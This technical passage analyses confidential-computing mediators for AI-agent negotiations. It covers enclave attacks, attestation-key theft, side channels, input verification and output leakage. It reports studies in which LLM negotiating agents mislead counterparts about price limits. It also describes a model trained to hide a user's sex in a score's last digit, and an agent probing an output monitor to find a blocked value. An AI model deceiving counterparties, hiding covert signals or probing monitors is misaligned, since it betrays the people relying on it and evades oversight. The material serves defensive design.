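The demonstrations differ in strength. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, even when an optional AMD feature stopped the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. The SKYFALL team recovered a disk-encryption key, but only after altering the test machine's software so that it paused at a convenient moment. The team says a real attacker could succeed without this change. SKYFALL requires the least access of the five, which makes it relevant to any mediator whose host might be dishonest.

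The remaining fix for Mior was due to reach server makers a month after the attack became public, and customers then depend on those companies to pass it on. Mior is the third attack by overlapping groups of researchers on the same table of memory permissions, which AMD's security co-processor fills in as a server starts. The fix for one of the earlier attacks did not prevent Mior. Updating a machine makes it safer, but only against flaws that researchers have reported.

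Buying Intel's processors instead does not avoid the problem. DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date Intel TDX system, its discoverers told The Hacker News (*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). Earlier attacks could only read data from such a system. In *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, Kovacs (2026) reported more than 200 newly disclosed vulnerabilities at Intel and AMD in November, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software. Some of the vulnerabilities reported that month still had no fix.

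### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a leak

An attacker who reads one enclave's memory learns the secrets that pass through that machine, but one who steals its attestation key can also deceive agents that have never used it. The attacker can use the key to sign the approved mediator's measurement on an ordinary computer. The buyer's agent finds a valid signature, the right measurement and its own nonce, and sends the 96 to a machine whose owner can read it. The agent would also accept a false price from that machine, so a stolen key undermines output verification as well as input privacy.

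The TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. An agent that compared the measurements with approved values would have rejected this forgery, but a forger can just as easily insert the approved values. The Hacker News reported that the researchers also used stolen keys to get around NVIDIA's protection for graphics processors. An attacker could run a language model outside an enclave and still appear to be running it in one.

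AMD designed SEV-SNP to limit the damage when somebody breaks an old version of its firmware. In outline, each chip starts from a root secret, s(255), and calculates a chain of further secrets by hashing:

`s(v − 1) = Hash(s(v))`

Firmware version v receives s(v) and uses it to derive the key that signs attestations. Hashes are easy to calculate and infeasible to reverse, so someone who breaks version 20 can work out the secrets for version 19 and below, but not for version 21, and a customer who accepts only version 21 is safe from that attacker.

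Shen and Qin obtained the root secret on EPYC Milan, which yields the keys for every firmware version. An attacker with that secret can forge an attestation that names the newest firmware, so requiring an update no longer helps. AMD had briefly acknowledged the first flaw in their attack chain in 2021, without technical details, but nobody had shown that it was exploitable. Principals who want to rely on attestation should exclude Milan processors, the only generation on which Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack.

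The forum post also quotes an earlier interposer paper, which recommends against letting just anyone add a machine to a trusted network. A list of approved machines helps here for the same reason it helps against relays. If the agent checks which machine a signature belongs to, a key stolen from an unlisted machine is useless.

### Why manufacturers exclude physical attacks

AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it is not fixing TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves unchanged an earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. The standard threat model for enclaves assumes that the host's software is malicious but that nobody tampers with the circuit board.

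This exclusion has an engineering reason as well as a commercial one. To stop an attacker from replacing new data with old, the processor must keep a record of the latest version of each block of memory where the attacker can't reach it, and check it whenever it reads the block. Intel and AMD left out this guarantee, called freshness, so that their enclaves could cover the very large memories of cloud servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare the result to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If somebody stops the owner from writing a new line, the old one remains and still looks valid.

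The lack of freshness also weakens erasure. If a mediator overwrites the 96 with zeros but the write never reaches memory, the old encrypted number stays there. TDX has an optional stronger mode that would prevent an attacker from tampering with another customer's virtual machine in this way. Even in that mode, an attacker with a DDRop device can forge the measurement of their own virtual machine.

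Memory encryption has another weakness that matters for simple negotiations. Intel describes TEE.fail as building a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their originals, which works for data with little variety. A reservation price between 1 and 128 is data of that kind.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects to the exclusion, arguing that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. Cloud companies sell enclaves as protection from the cloud company itself, which has physical access to all of its machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who could install an interposer, including technicians with access to the racks, anyone who handles the hardware in transit, and officials with legal powers to demand access. Installation can be brief, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

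Schneier's objection is decisive only for some mediators, depending on who hosts them. If the buyer's firm owns the machine, it has unlimited time alone with the hardware and a financial reason to use it, so the enclave gives the seller little protection. If the host is a large cloud company with no interest in the price, an attacker would have to bribe or plant an employee to learn a number that may be worth very little. Because the system's security depends partly on the host, the principals should choose the host together.

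### Whether graphics memory is encrypted

A mediator that uses a language model also places secrets in the memory of a graphics processor. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that NVIDIA's confidential mode keeps data encrypted in this memory, but their list of what the mode encrypts includes only data copied between the main processor and the graphics processor, commands sent to the graphics processor, and traffic between graphics processors. They identify no mechanism that encrypts the memory itself.

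Their list fits a design in which the hardware encrypts the connections and blocks outside software from reading the memory. Such access control would stop a dishonest hypervisor but, unlike encryption, would not protect the contents from someone who read the memory chips directly. Reading those chips is harder than reading a server's main memory, because the memory of NVIDIA's data-centre processors sits in the same package as the processor and has no slot for an interposer. The principals should assume that they have only access control unless NVIDIA's documentation states that their chip encrypts its memory.

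### What a host can learn without decrypting anything

Even perfect encryption leaves side channels, which are unintended signals such as the length of a message or the time it takes to produce. Suppose the mediator answers either "no deal" or "deal at 80". The second answer is three characters longer, so a host that sees only encrypted text can tell whether the parties agreed. Padding every answer to the same length removes this signal. A language model that sends its answer a word at a time also reveals the length of each word, so the mediator should wait until the answer is complete and send it as one block.

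Response times need similar treatment. Duddu and He's system takes much longer when it has to rewrite an answer, so a host that times the responses could infer that the model's first answer included something it shouldn't have. A mediator can avoid this by releasing every answer at a fixed time after the session starts, but every session then takes as long as the slowest one.

Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's confidential mode removes some of the finer signals by restricting precise timers on the graphics processor and disabling the usual tools for recording its activity. They had to turn on a debugging mode to trace individual operations, so an agent should check that the attestation shows debugging is off.

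The pattern of memory access is harder to hide. Duddu and He give the example of Alice, who holds a private database of patient notes, and Bob, a physician who asks which record describes a particular kind of chest pain. A typical system would search for the most similar records and load only those. Even if the host couldn't read the question or the notes, it could see which records were loaded and learn something about Bob's question and Alice's patients.

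Duddu and He's system instead passes every record through the model once, in a cycle they call a carousel. The model keeps a running note for each question, adds to it whenever a record is relevant, and answers from the note at the end. The order of access reveals nothing because the system reads every record whatever the question. In their tests, the rate at which an observer could recover the target record fell from 0.63 to 0.05.

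This protection takes a lot of computation for large databases, because the model must read every record to answer a question about one. An older cryptographic technique, oblivious RAM, hides which entry a program retrieves without making it read everything, but it finds records by position rather than meaning. A carousel must also keep a constant pace, because if the model took longer over relevant records while adding to its note, the delay would reveal which ones they were.

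The manufacturers leave most of the work of defending against side channels to software developers. AMD's bulletin *TDXRay* (2026) covers research in which a host traced the memory accesses of Intel TDX machines, and it treats such side channels as out of scope. Another AMD bulletin, *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026), advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, which go through the same steps whatever the secret is, and to avoid secret-dependent data accesses.

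That advice is easy to follow for the midpoint rule, because the program can calculate the midpoint every time, compare the two limits, and then choose between two answers of equal length. It is much harder for a language model, because longer documents take longer to read and many current models send each piece of text through only some parts of the network, depending on the text. Duddu and He place side-channel attacks on the enclave itself outside their threat model, and the carousel addresses only the choice of records. This is another reason for a mediator to use ordinary code wherever it can do the job.

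### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

Since enclaves can fail, Stephenson and colleagues ask how valuable a secret can be before it becomes worth stealing. They propose splitting it among enclaves run by different providers, so that any k enclaves can together reconstruct it but k − 1 learn nothing. Security then depends on whether k providers would profit from colluding.

Suppose that each provider's breach has a probability p of being noticed, independently of the others, and that a single detection exposes the whole group. The colluders escape only if all k breaches go unnoticed, which has probability (1 − p)^k. In that case they share the secret's value, ω, and each gets ω/k. Otherwise each pays a penalty, C. Collusion does not pay if

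`(1 − p)^k × ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)^k) × C`

Multiplying both sides by k and dividing by (1 − p)^k gives the largest value that the arrangement can protect:

`ω ≤ k(1 − (1 − p)^k)C / (1 − p)^k`

Stephenson and colleagues arrive at this formula, but it does not follow from the inequality they print just before it. That inequality uses p^k as the probability of punishment, as if the colluders were punished only when all their breaches were discovered. With p = 0.1 and k = 3, that probability would be one in a thousand, and the limit would be only 0.003C.

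The second column of the table shows the limit from the correct derivation. The third uses a lower chance of detection. The fourth drops the independence assumption and assumes instead that either all the breaches are detected or none are, which changes the limit to kpC / (1 − p).

| Providers needed (k) | p = 0.1, independent | p = 0.01, independent | p = 0.1, all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11C | 0.01C | 0.11C |
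| 3 | 1.12C | 0.09C | 0.33C |
| 5 | 3.47C | 0.26C | 0.56C |

With independent detection, the limit rises quickly because each additional provider reduces everyone's share and adds another chance of detection. In the price negotiation, a buyer who knew the seller would accept as little as 64 could pay 65 instead of 80, so the secret is worth 15 units. If p is 0.1, it takes a penalty of at least 135 units to deter a single provider from selling it. With five providers, a penalty of about 4.3 units each is enough.

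The independence assumption is doubtful, however. Five providers that use the same AMD processor share its flaws, and an investigation that uncovers one breach may well uncover the others. The model also assumes that the providers must split the proceeds, but a single outsider who used one flaw to break into all five enclaves would keep the whole value. If one detection event also covered all the breaches, the limit would fall back to 0.11C however many providers there were.

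The value of p is also uncertain. Stephenson and colleagues expect attacks to leave traces, such as entries in a platform's logs, but the DDRop researchers copied a virtual machine's memory and then restored the original data, so the victim showed no sign of tampering. Attacks like that could push p well below 0.1, and at p = 0.01 even five providers protect only about a quarter of C.

A more basic difficulty with splitting the secret is that a buyer's agent cannot inspect an invention that exists only in pieces. If one enclave puts the pieces together, an attacker can get the secret by breaking that enclave alone while the bargaining lasts. If the enclaves instead compute jointly on the pieces, they must use multi-party methods that are too slow for language models. Splitting therefore protects a secret in storage better than one in use. For a mediator that has to read the secret, the figure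 for k = 1 is the safer guide.

If an invention is worth more than the limit, the seller can disclose just a part whose value is within the limit. Stephenson and colleagues show that partial disclosure still leaves both sides better off than no disclosure.

### When an enclave gives input privacy

ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French national cybersecurity agency, judges that enclaves have vulnerabilities and lack security certifications, but still make attacks by the host harder and add a significant layer of defence. Two agents can reasonably rely on that layer to keep their inputs private, leaving aside what the released result gives away, under the following conditions:

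- Each agent checks the signature, measurement and nonce before it sends anything, and refuses an enclave with debugging turned on.
- Each agent also requires firmware that includes the fixes for known flaws. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, for example, lists the minimum version that a verifier should accept for each family of processors.
- The machine does not belong to a family whose attestation keys attackers can extract, and it is on a list that both principals approved.
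- The encryption key for the channel comes from inside the enclave, appears in the attestation, and lasts for one session.
- The host has no stake in the outcome, is not working with either side, and controls who can touch the machine.
- The length and timing of messages, and the order in which the program reads its data, do not depend on the secrets.
- The program erases every copy of the inputs, including those on the graphics processor.
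- The secret is worth less to a thief than the expected penalty for stealing it.

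## Input verification: checking where an agent's statements come from

Attestation covers the program an enclave runs, not the inputs agents send to it, so the enclave processes a false number the same way as a true one. If the seller's agent enters 90 instead of the true figure of 64, the midpoint rule sets a price of 93, and the seller gains 13 units over the price 64 would have produced.

Lies also destroy deals. Suppose each side thinks the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 128. In an equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson described in 1983, in which neither side can do better by changing its approach alone, a buyer with limit b and a seller with limit s enter these numbers instead of the truth:

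`buyer enters 2b/3 + 10⅔`

`seller enters 2s/3 + 32`

If the buyer's limit is 96 and the seller's is 64, both enter 74⅔ and the deal just goes through. If the seller's limit were 65, it would enter 75⅓ and the talks would fail, although the two sides had 31 units to share. Every deal worth less than 32 units fails like this, so on average the two sides lose about 16% of the possible gains.

Language models mislead each other about their price limits. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain over groceries in repeated rounds of the midpoint rule. In one exchange, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price, which was 51% above its limit. A separate model scored honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) through 1 (misleading but technically true) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest). When one agent knew both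 limits and the other knew only its own, the informed agent averaged between 1.0 and 1.3.

These agents gained little from misleading the other side, because they also opened with softer offers and conceded more. But when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its profit, it bargained better and became less honest. *PieArena* (2026) found that agents that told one more lie per message than their counterpart got a share about 3 percentage points larger. This is only a correlation, but anyone building a mediator should expect false inputs.

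### What a counterparty may want to know

A buyer who doubts the seller's number could have four different questions in mind, and the enclave answers only one of them by itself.

| Question | What settles it | What the enclave contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Did anybody alter the input after the agent sent it? | An encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave, and protected memory | The whole answer, as long as the hardware withstands attack |
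| Who submitted it? | A signature made with a key that the other side recognises | It can check the signature, but the principals must supply the accepted keys |
| Which source did it come from? | A signed document or credential, or a record fetched directly from the source | It can fetch and check the record, but the principals must choose the sources |
| Is it true? | The honesty of the source, other records that agree with it, and penalties for lying | Nothing by itself |

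Knowing who submitted a number also doesn't establish that they had permission. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) separates evidence of an agent's identity from evidence that a principal gave it authority. For example, a genuine agent of the seller's firm might have no right to sell these goods.

People most often confuse the last two questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. The program can prove which website the report came from, but not that it is raining in New York. A report from a reliable source is often good evidence, but somebody still has to decide whether the source is reliable.

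### Signatures, credentials and proofs

A digital signature on a document works like the one in an attestation, except that the sender signs a hash of the document instead of a measurement. To rely on the signature, the recipient must also know whose key made it. On the web, certificate authorities keep the lists that connect names to keys, as OpenMined explains.

In the price negotiation, the seller's principal could sign a mandate that names its agent's key, the goods and an expiry date. The agent would then sign its number together with a nonce for the session, so that nobody could resubmit an old number.

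A signature covers the whole document, which brings back the bundling problem. If the seller blacks out one line of a signed invoice, the hash changes and the signature fails. Selective-disclosure credentials avoid this. In one simple design, the issuer hashes each field with its own random number and signs the list of hashes. The holder can then reveal one field and its random number, and the recipient checks that hashing them gives the value on the signed list. Without the random numbers, a recipient could find a hidden price by hashing every number from 1 to 128.

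A zero-knowledge proof can hide even the field itself. It convinces a verifier that a public statement, x, is true without revealing the secret evidence for it, w. In the notation that Allen and colleagues use, the prover shows that the pair satisfies an agreed relation R:

`(x, w) ∈ R`

For example, x could be "this supplier charged the seller at least 60", and w could be the signed invoice. R holds if the supplier's signature is valid and the price on the invoice is 60 or more. The buyer learns that the statement is true but doesn't see the exact price.

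Such proofs are practical for simple statements like this one, but much less practical for a language model's reading of a document. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which proving one run of a neural network with about 18 million parameters took around a minute, and useful language models have billions of parameters. The prover must also hold all the evidence, so a single proof cannot compare secrets that the buyer and seller refuse to show each other.

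### Fetching a record from its source

Bank statements, order histories and supplier portals usually carry no signature that a third party can check. A website's encrypted connection protects the data on its way to the user, but the website and the user share the key. The user could therefore forge a page and encrypt it with the same key or, more easily, forge a screenshot.

Engineers call a system that fetches outside data and vouches for its source an oracle. Allen and colleagues compare three designs that work with existing websites, and all three keep the user from forging the data:

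- **An enclave fetches the page.** The user gives it a password or access token, and it logs in, reads the record and signs the result. This requires trust in the hardware, but it is the only practical design for large computations on private data.
- **The user and a second party share the connection.** They use multi-party computation so that neither holds the whole key. The user can then prove simple facts about the page without giving anyone the password.
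- **The second party relays the traffic.** This is faster and simpler, but an attacker who can redirect internet traffic may defeat it.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes how AI agents can use the shared connection. The second party, called a notary, signs a commitment to the agent's conversation with the website without seeing what it contains, and the agent later reveals only the parts it chooses. If the seller controlled the notary, the seller would hold the whole key and could forge the record, so the principals should choose the notary jointly.

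### How πCreds derives a claim from private records

A fetched record may still need interpretation. A seller's cost could be spread across invoices, delivery charges and emails in different formats. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, built a system in which a language model reads such records inside an enclave and issues a signed claim about them. The name is short for "Privately Inferred Credentials". It works as follows:

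1. After checking the enclave's attestation, the user sends an encrypted request that names the data sources and includes the access tokens. The enclave refuses any source that is not on an approved list.
2. The enclave logs in, fetches the records and removes what the claim does not need.
3. A language model reads the records under a fixed, public prompt and produces the claim.
4. The enclave signs a credential containing the prompt, the claim and the names of the sources, but not the tokens or the records.

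In one example, a model reads a person's bank transactions and payroll emails, concludes that the person has had stable employment for 12 months, and adds a sentence of evidence. A landlord could check the resulting credential without contacting the enclave again, and could read the prompt to see what the model was asked to decide.

Breckenridge and colleagues tested eight small open models on real Amazon purchase histories. With 50 purchases, the best model for simple questions always identified whether a given item was present, but found the highest price only 83% of the time. Ordinary code would do both perfectly. Another model rated the buyer's expertise in electronics from 1 to 10. Its ratings were on average 0.45 points from the nearest of three leading models' ratings, which often differed from each other by one or two points. The credential therefore certifies that a rating is close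 to what other models would give, which is weaker than certifying expertise.

They then tested whether a dishonest user could manipulate the rating. A user cannot rewrite a purchase history at the retailer, but can add to it by buying things. They started with histories of 20 purchases and searched for extra purchases that would mislead the model. Spending up to $20 increased the average error from 0.45 to 1.24 points, and spending up to $100 increased it to 1.75. An attacker who could insert any text could distort the rating as much as they liked for free.

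Authentication therefore made cheating cost money, though not much. The search pushed ratings away from the reference in either direction, so it doesn't show how much a higher rating would cost. Breckenridge and colleagues consider their attack fairly simple and expect better ones to do more damage, although larger models would probably resist better. A mediator should prefer records that the claimant cannot easily add to. For example, a seller can email itself for free but has to move money to create a bank payment.

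The model can also leak what it reads. In another test, the party requesting the credential supplied a model trained to hide the user's sex in the last digit of a score from 0 to 100. When every score had to stay within 5 points of the honest one, an observer could recover the user's sex 55 to 65% of the time, slightly better than guessing. Without that limit, the observer could recover it 97 to 100% of the time. A written explanation beside the score would leave more room to hide information. In the price negotiation, the buyer should therefore not supply the model that reads the seller's accounts, and the model should answer only yes or no.

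Breckenridge and colleagues prove their protocol secure assuming that the enclave works perfectly. They also assume that nobody has physical access to the machine and that the data sources don't help the user cheat. Their prototype runs on Google's cloud, where Google signs the attestation instead of Intel, and Google's tools link the running program to the published code. Google therefore both hosts the enclave and attests to it. If an attacker compromises an enclave even briefly, any false credentials the enclave signs during that time remain valid afterwards.

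### Showing the evidence to the enclave instead of the buyer

Outside an enclave, the seller can make its claim more believable by showing the buyer more evidence, but the evidence may reveal its suppliers, volumes and margins. Trask and colleagues describe this tension between privacy and verification. A mediator in an enclave eases it by examining the whole document and releasing only a verdict. Similarly, a program can inspect every detail on a driver's licence and show a barman only that the customer is old enough.

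The seller has another reason to keep the exact number inside the enclave. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models bargained over a price. In some trials the agents learned only whether a profitable deal existed, and in others they learned both sides' exact values. A score of 1 meant an equal split and 0 meant no deal. With exact values, Grok 4.7's average score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, while GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.71 to 0.83. A principal who doesn't know how the other side's model will react is safer releasing only the verdict.

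Both principals must agree beforehand on which sources are acceptable, how recent a record must be, and what happens if a check fails. Otherwise the seller can choose a test it knows it will pass.

### A signed invoice for 64

Suppose the seller's agent claims that the goods cost its principal 64 and supports this with a supplier's signed invoice. The mediator could check the claim as follows:

1. It verifies the signature with the supplier's public key, taken from a register that both principals accept.
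2. It confirms that the invoice names the seller, covers the goods on offer, and has a date within the agreed period.
3. It compares the price on the invoice with the claimed cost.
4. It releases "supported" or "not supported", and erases the invoice.

If every check succeeds, the buyer knows that somebody with the supplier's key signed an invoice charging the seller 64 for these goods, but not what the seller actually paid. If the supplier has agreed to return 14 in a side rebate, the true cost is 50. Under the midpoint rule, the price should be 73 instead of 80, so hiding the rebate earns the seller an extra 7 units.

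The seller may also have bought some of the same goods elsewhere for 52 and withheld that invoice. A signature protects the contents of a document but gives no evidence about documents the agent didn't submit. Or the supplier may be a sister company, in which case the two can put any price they like on a genuine invoice.

Authenticated retrieval helps with withheld evidence because the mediator can fetch a full list of purchases instead of accepting the one the seller picked. Bank records of payments in both directions would reveal an ordinary rebate, but not one that the supplier paid to a different company or disguised as a discount on other goods. The principals could require the supplier to sign a statement that no rebate exists, so that it could be sued for lying. The mediator should then include a hash of the invoice in its result, since a court may need to identify the document after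 the mediator has erased its copy.

### Why a reservation price is harder to verify than a cost

Verifying a seller's cost does not establish its reservation price. A seller that paid 64 might accept 50 to clear its warehouse, or refuse 80 because it expects a better offer next month. A bank statement can show that the buyer has 96 to spend, but not that it would spend it on these goods. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) treats a reservation price as equivalent to a private value, meaning what the item is worth to that party. There may be no outside record of that value. A signed instruction from the seller to its agent would not verify it, because the seller can write any number in the instruction.

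When an agent's limit depends on another offer, that offer is better evidence than the invoice. If a rival buyer has made a binding offer of 64, the seller has no reason to accept less. What the seller might withhold weakens the invoice but not this evidence, because a higher rival offer would only strengthen the seller's position. Likewise, the buyer can use another supplier's binding quote of 96 to show that it need not pay more. The offers must be binding, because otherwise a friend could sign a false one at no risk.

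The principals could also stop using private limits and set the price at the verified cost plus a fixed margin. With a cost of 64 and a margin of 16, the price is again 80. But the seller then has more reason to inflate its cost, because each extra unit of cost raises the price by a full unit instead of half.

An invention is easier to check in one respect because the buyer's agent can inspect it directly, but the agent still can't tell whether the accompanying test results are real. For hidden data whose quality becomes clear only in use, OpenMined suggests signed reviews from earlier users. Reviews help sellers who return to the market often, but the first buyer has none to rely on.

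### What verified disclosure makes possible

Suppose that both limits do come from binding rival offers, so each side can prove its own. The seller still shouldn't volunteer its proof. If the buyer knows that the seller's number is genuine but can still lie about its own, the buyer's best entry, under the same beliefs as before, is two thirds of its limit, or 64. The price is then 64, and the buyer takes the whole gain. The seller would do better to prove its limit only if the buyer does the same.

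DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study what agents can achieve with conditions of this kind. They assume the following:

- A player can disclose its exact private information or keep it secret, but cannot disclose a false version.
- Each player commits to a device, which determines both what the player does and to whom it discloses, depending on the devices that the others choose.
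- The players start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible set of private facts is.
- They can all see a trustworthy random signal, which they can use to coordinate.

Under these assumptions, an outcome can be an equilibrium if it meets two conditions. It must be feasible, meaning that some joint plan produces it. It must also be "interim individually rational", meaning that each player expects at least as much from it as it could secure if the others punished it. For a player j with private information tⱼ and expected payoff xⱼ, this requires a single punishment plan τ for the others such that, whatever tⱼ is,

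`xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ max over aⱼ of E[uⱼ(t, aⱼ, τ)]`

The right-hand side is the most that j can expect if it chooses its best action, aⱼ, against the punishment without knowing the others' secrets. In the price negotiation, the punishment is a refusal to trade, so the other side gains nothing. Any rule under which neither side expects a loss therefore qualifies.

In equilibrium, each device checks whether the others are the agreed ones. If they are, it discloses its player's information and carries out the plan. If one player has submitted a different device, the other devices withhold their players' information from that player and punish them. The punished player gets no more than the plan offered, so nobody benefits from deviating.

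Without verification, an outcome must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no player would profit by claiming to have different private information. The honest midpoint price fails this test because a seller with a limit of 64 would rather claim a limit of 90. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the requirement because disclosures in their model are always true. Both sides would then enter their real limits, and the deals worth less than 32 units would go through. The condition on punishment excludes some efficient outcomes, although the paper describes its result as covering all of them. For instance, a sale at 10 would be efficient, but the seller would refuse it.

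The main example is a country with a strong army and a hidden weak point. Suppose it would win a war over some territory with probability 0.7, or 0.4 if its army were weak, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory's value by fighting. A rival that thinks the army is probably weak offers 0.3, which only a weak country would accept. The strong country can expect 0.6 from fighting, so it fights. Inspectors could prove its strength, but they would also discover the weak point, which the rival would then attack. With conditional disclosure, the country admits inspectors only if the rival has committed to a fair offer and to leaving the weak point alone.

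An enclave can sometimes make the condition unnecessary. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the country could simply reveal its strength if it could do so without exposing the weak point. The rival would take silence as a sign of weakness, so a strong country would want to reveal its strength. A mediator that inspects everything and releases only "strong" makes this partial disclosure possible. Partial disclosure doesn't help in every game. In an auction where even the loser pays its bid, two firms may both keep their valuations secret and bid more than they need to, although conditional disclosure would leave both better off.

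The devices are harder to build than to define. Those in the theorem cooperate only with exact copies of the agreed devices, so a harmless difference in the code would trigger punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton also design programs that judge each other by what they do. To avoid simulating each other forever, these programs sometimes cooperate unconditionally, with a small probability ε at each step. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most

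`δ = ū × ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)`

where ū is the largest payoff any player could receive. If ū is 100 and ε is 1%, the limit is about 2 units.

The programs must still be able to read each other's code without reading each other's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out something another agent refused to disclose. They also warn that agents from different developers may not understand each other's commitments. A shared mediator eases this problem because both principals can read one program in advance and check its measurement, instead of interpreting each other's agents.

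## Output privacy: limiting what the result gives away

An enclave can hide every input from the host and still reveal one, because the mediator has to release an answer that depends on the inputs. Under the midpoint rule, as noted earlier, each side can calculate the other's limit from the price and its own limit, even if nobody has broken the hardware or altered the program. For example, a seller with a limit of 64 who sees a price of 80 can calculate that the buyer's limit is 2 × 80 − 64 = 96.

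Even the cryptographers' ideal third party reveals whatever can be inferred from its answer, which *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) calls "acceptable leakage". The principals may not find this leakage acceptable, but they can measure it before agreeing on a rule and choose one that reveals less.

### What a single answer reveals

Suppose the seller thinks that every buyer's limit from 1 to 128 is equally likely. It would need seven yes-or-no questions to identify the right one, because 2⁷ = 128, so the secret contains 7 bits of information. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) measures how much uncertainty about a secret remains once an attacker has seen the output and combined it with their own input. For equally likely limits, the average is

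`remaining bits = sum over outputs o of (nₒ / 128) × log₂ nₒ`

where nₒ is the number of buyer's limits that would produce output o. With a seller's limit of 64, each buyer's limit from 64 upwards produces a different price, so a deal leaves no uncertainty. The 63 lower limits all produce "no deal", which leaves about 6 bits. On average 2.9 bits remain, so the midpoint rule reveals 4.1 of the 7.

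The table compares this with two rules that reveal less. In the second, the mediator rounds the midpoint to the nearest 10 and declares no deal if the rounded price is beyond either limit. In the third, the principals fix a price of 80 in advance, and the mediator says only whether both sides accept it.

| Rule | What the seller concludes when the buyer's limit is 96 | Average bits revealed, out of 7 | Cost |
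|---|---|---|---|
| Exact midpoint | The limit is 96 | 4.1 | None |
| Midpoint rounded to the nearest 10 | The limit is between 86 and 105 | 1.8 | Some deals worth less than 10 units fail |
| Price fixed at 80 | The limit is at least 80 | 1.0 | Deals fail whenever 80 is beyond either limit |

A fixed price also removes the reason to lie, since neither agent's number can change it. If both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 128, a price fixed at 64 achieves 75% of the possible gains from trade. The midpoint rule achieves about 84% in the equilibrium described earlier, where both agents shade their numbers. The fixed price therefore gives up about 9% of the possible gains in exchange for more privacy, which may be worthwhile for firms that will bargain with each other again. Shading does not provide the same privacy, because a seller that knows the buyer's formula can work backwards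 from the price to the buyer's number, and from that number to the buyer's limit.

When a language model produces the answer, the principals can restrict its format. Shumailov and colleagues suggest, for example, allowing only a number from 1 to 10 and having a separate program in its own enclave filter out anything else. An output with m possible values reveals at most log₂ m bits, or about 3.3 bits for a ten-point scale, if its timing and length are also fixed. This limit holds however badly the model behaves, so it protects more reliably than any training or instruction.

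However, the ceiling limits how much the answer reveals, but not which facts it reveals. A single bit is enough to reveal to the seller that the buyer is about to go bankrupt. The ceiling also applies to each run separately, so an agent that can run the mediator again can learn more.

### Repeated runs

Suppose the mediator first reports only whether a deal is possible, and either side can then cancel. The seller's agent can enter 65, 97, 81, 89, 93, 95 and 96 in turn. Each answer halves the number of possible limits, so seven answers reveal the buyer's limit of 96. If the mediator announces the midpoint price before the agents can cancel, the seller's agent needs only one run. It enters 1, sees a price of 48.5, computes 2 × 48.5 − 1 = 96, and cancels.

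Binding deals prevent both tricks, because a seller that enters 1 must sell at 48.5, 15.5 units below its limit. NDAI agreements bind the parties in this way.

But the seller's agent still loses nothing by being refused, so it can enter 128, then 127, and so on down. After 32 refusals, it enters 96 and gets a deal at that price. It has learned the buyer's limit exactly and taken all 32 units of gain.

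The simplest remedy is to allow each pair of principals one run per item. An agent then cannot correct a typing error or act on its principal's change of mind. The limit also fails if the host can reset the count by restarting the mediator. A weaker version requires both agents to resubmit their numbers for every run, so the buyer's agent at least notices repeated attempts and can leave.

The mediator could instead charge for each refusal. Stepping down from 128 one unit at a time earns the seller 16 units more than the honest price of 80, so a charge of half a unit for each of the 32 refusals would cancel the profit. But the seller can take bigger steps. If it enters 124, 114, 104 and 94, it gets three refusals and then a price of 95, so the charge would have to be 5 units per refusal to cancel the profit. Honest agents would also pay this charge whenever no deal was possible.

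### What a refusal reveals

A refusal reveals more when it includes a reason. If the mediator reports that a price exceeded the buyer's budget cap, the seller learns that the cap is below that price. The mediator should therefore send the same message for every refusal that depends on the other side's secrets.

The drawback is that an agent can't correct an honest mistake, such as an expired invoice. The mediator can avoid much of this problem by checking each side's documents before either agent submits a number, and reporting any fault only to the side that supplied the document.

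Even a refusal that gives no reason can leak information. *Query Auditing*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, covers databases that refuse to answer a question when the answer would expose somebody's data. Suppose a database has already disclosed that three firms' bids add up to 15, and somebody asks for the largest bid. If the largest is 5, all three bids must be 5, so the database refuses to answer. If it refuses only in that case, the refusal reveals that each firm bid 5.

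The solution is a "simulatable" auditor, which decides whether to refuse using only the questions so far and the answers it has already given, not the actual data. The person asking could predict the refusal from the same information, so they learn nothing from it. Such an auditor must refuse more often. In this example, it can never disclose the largest bid after disclosing the total, because one possible answer would reveal every bid.

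An output monitor, a component inside the enclave that checks proposed results for protected information, can have the same flaw. If it blocks only answers that contain the buyer's real limit, an agent can find that limit by prompting the model to mention different numbers and seeing which one the monitor blocks.

### Differential privacy

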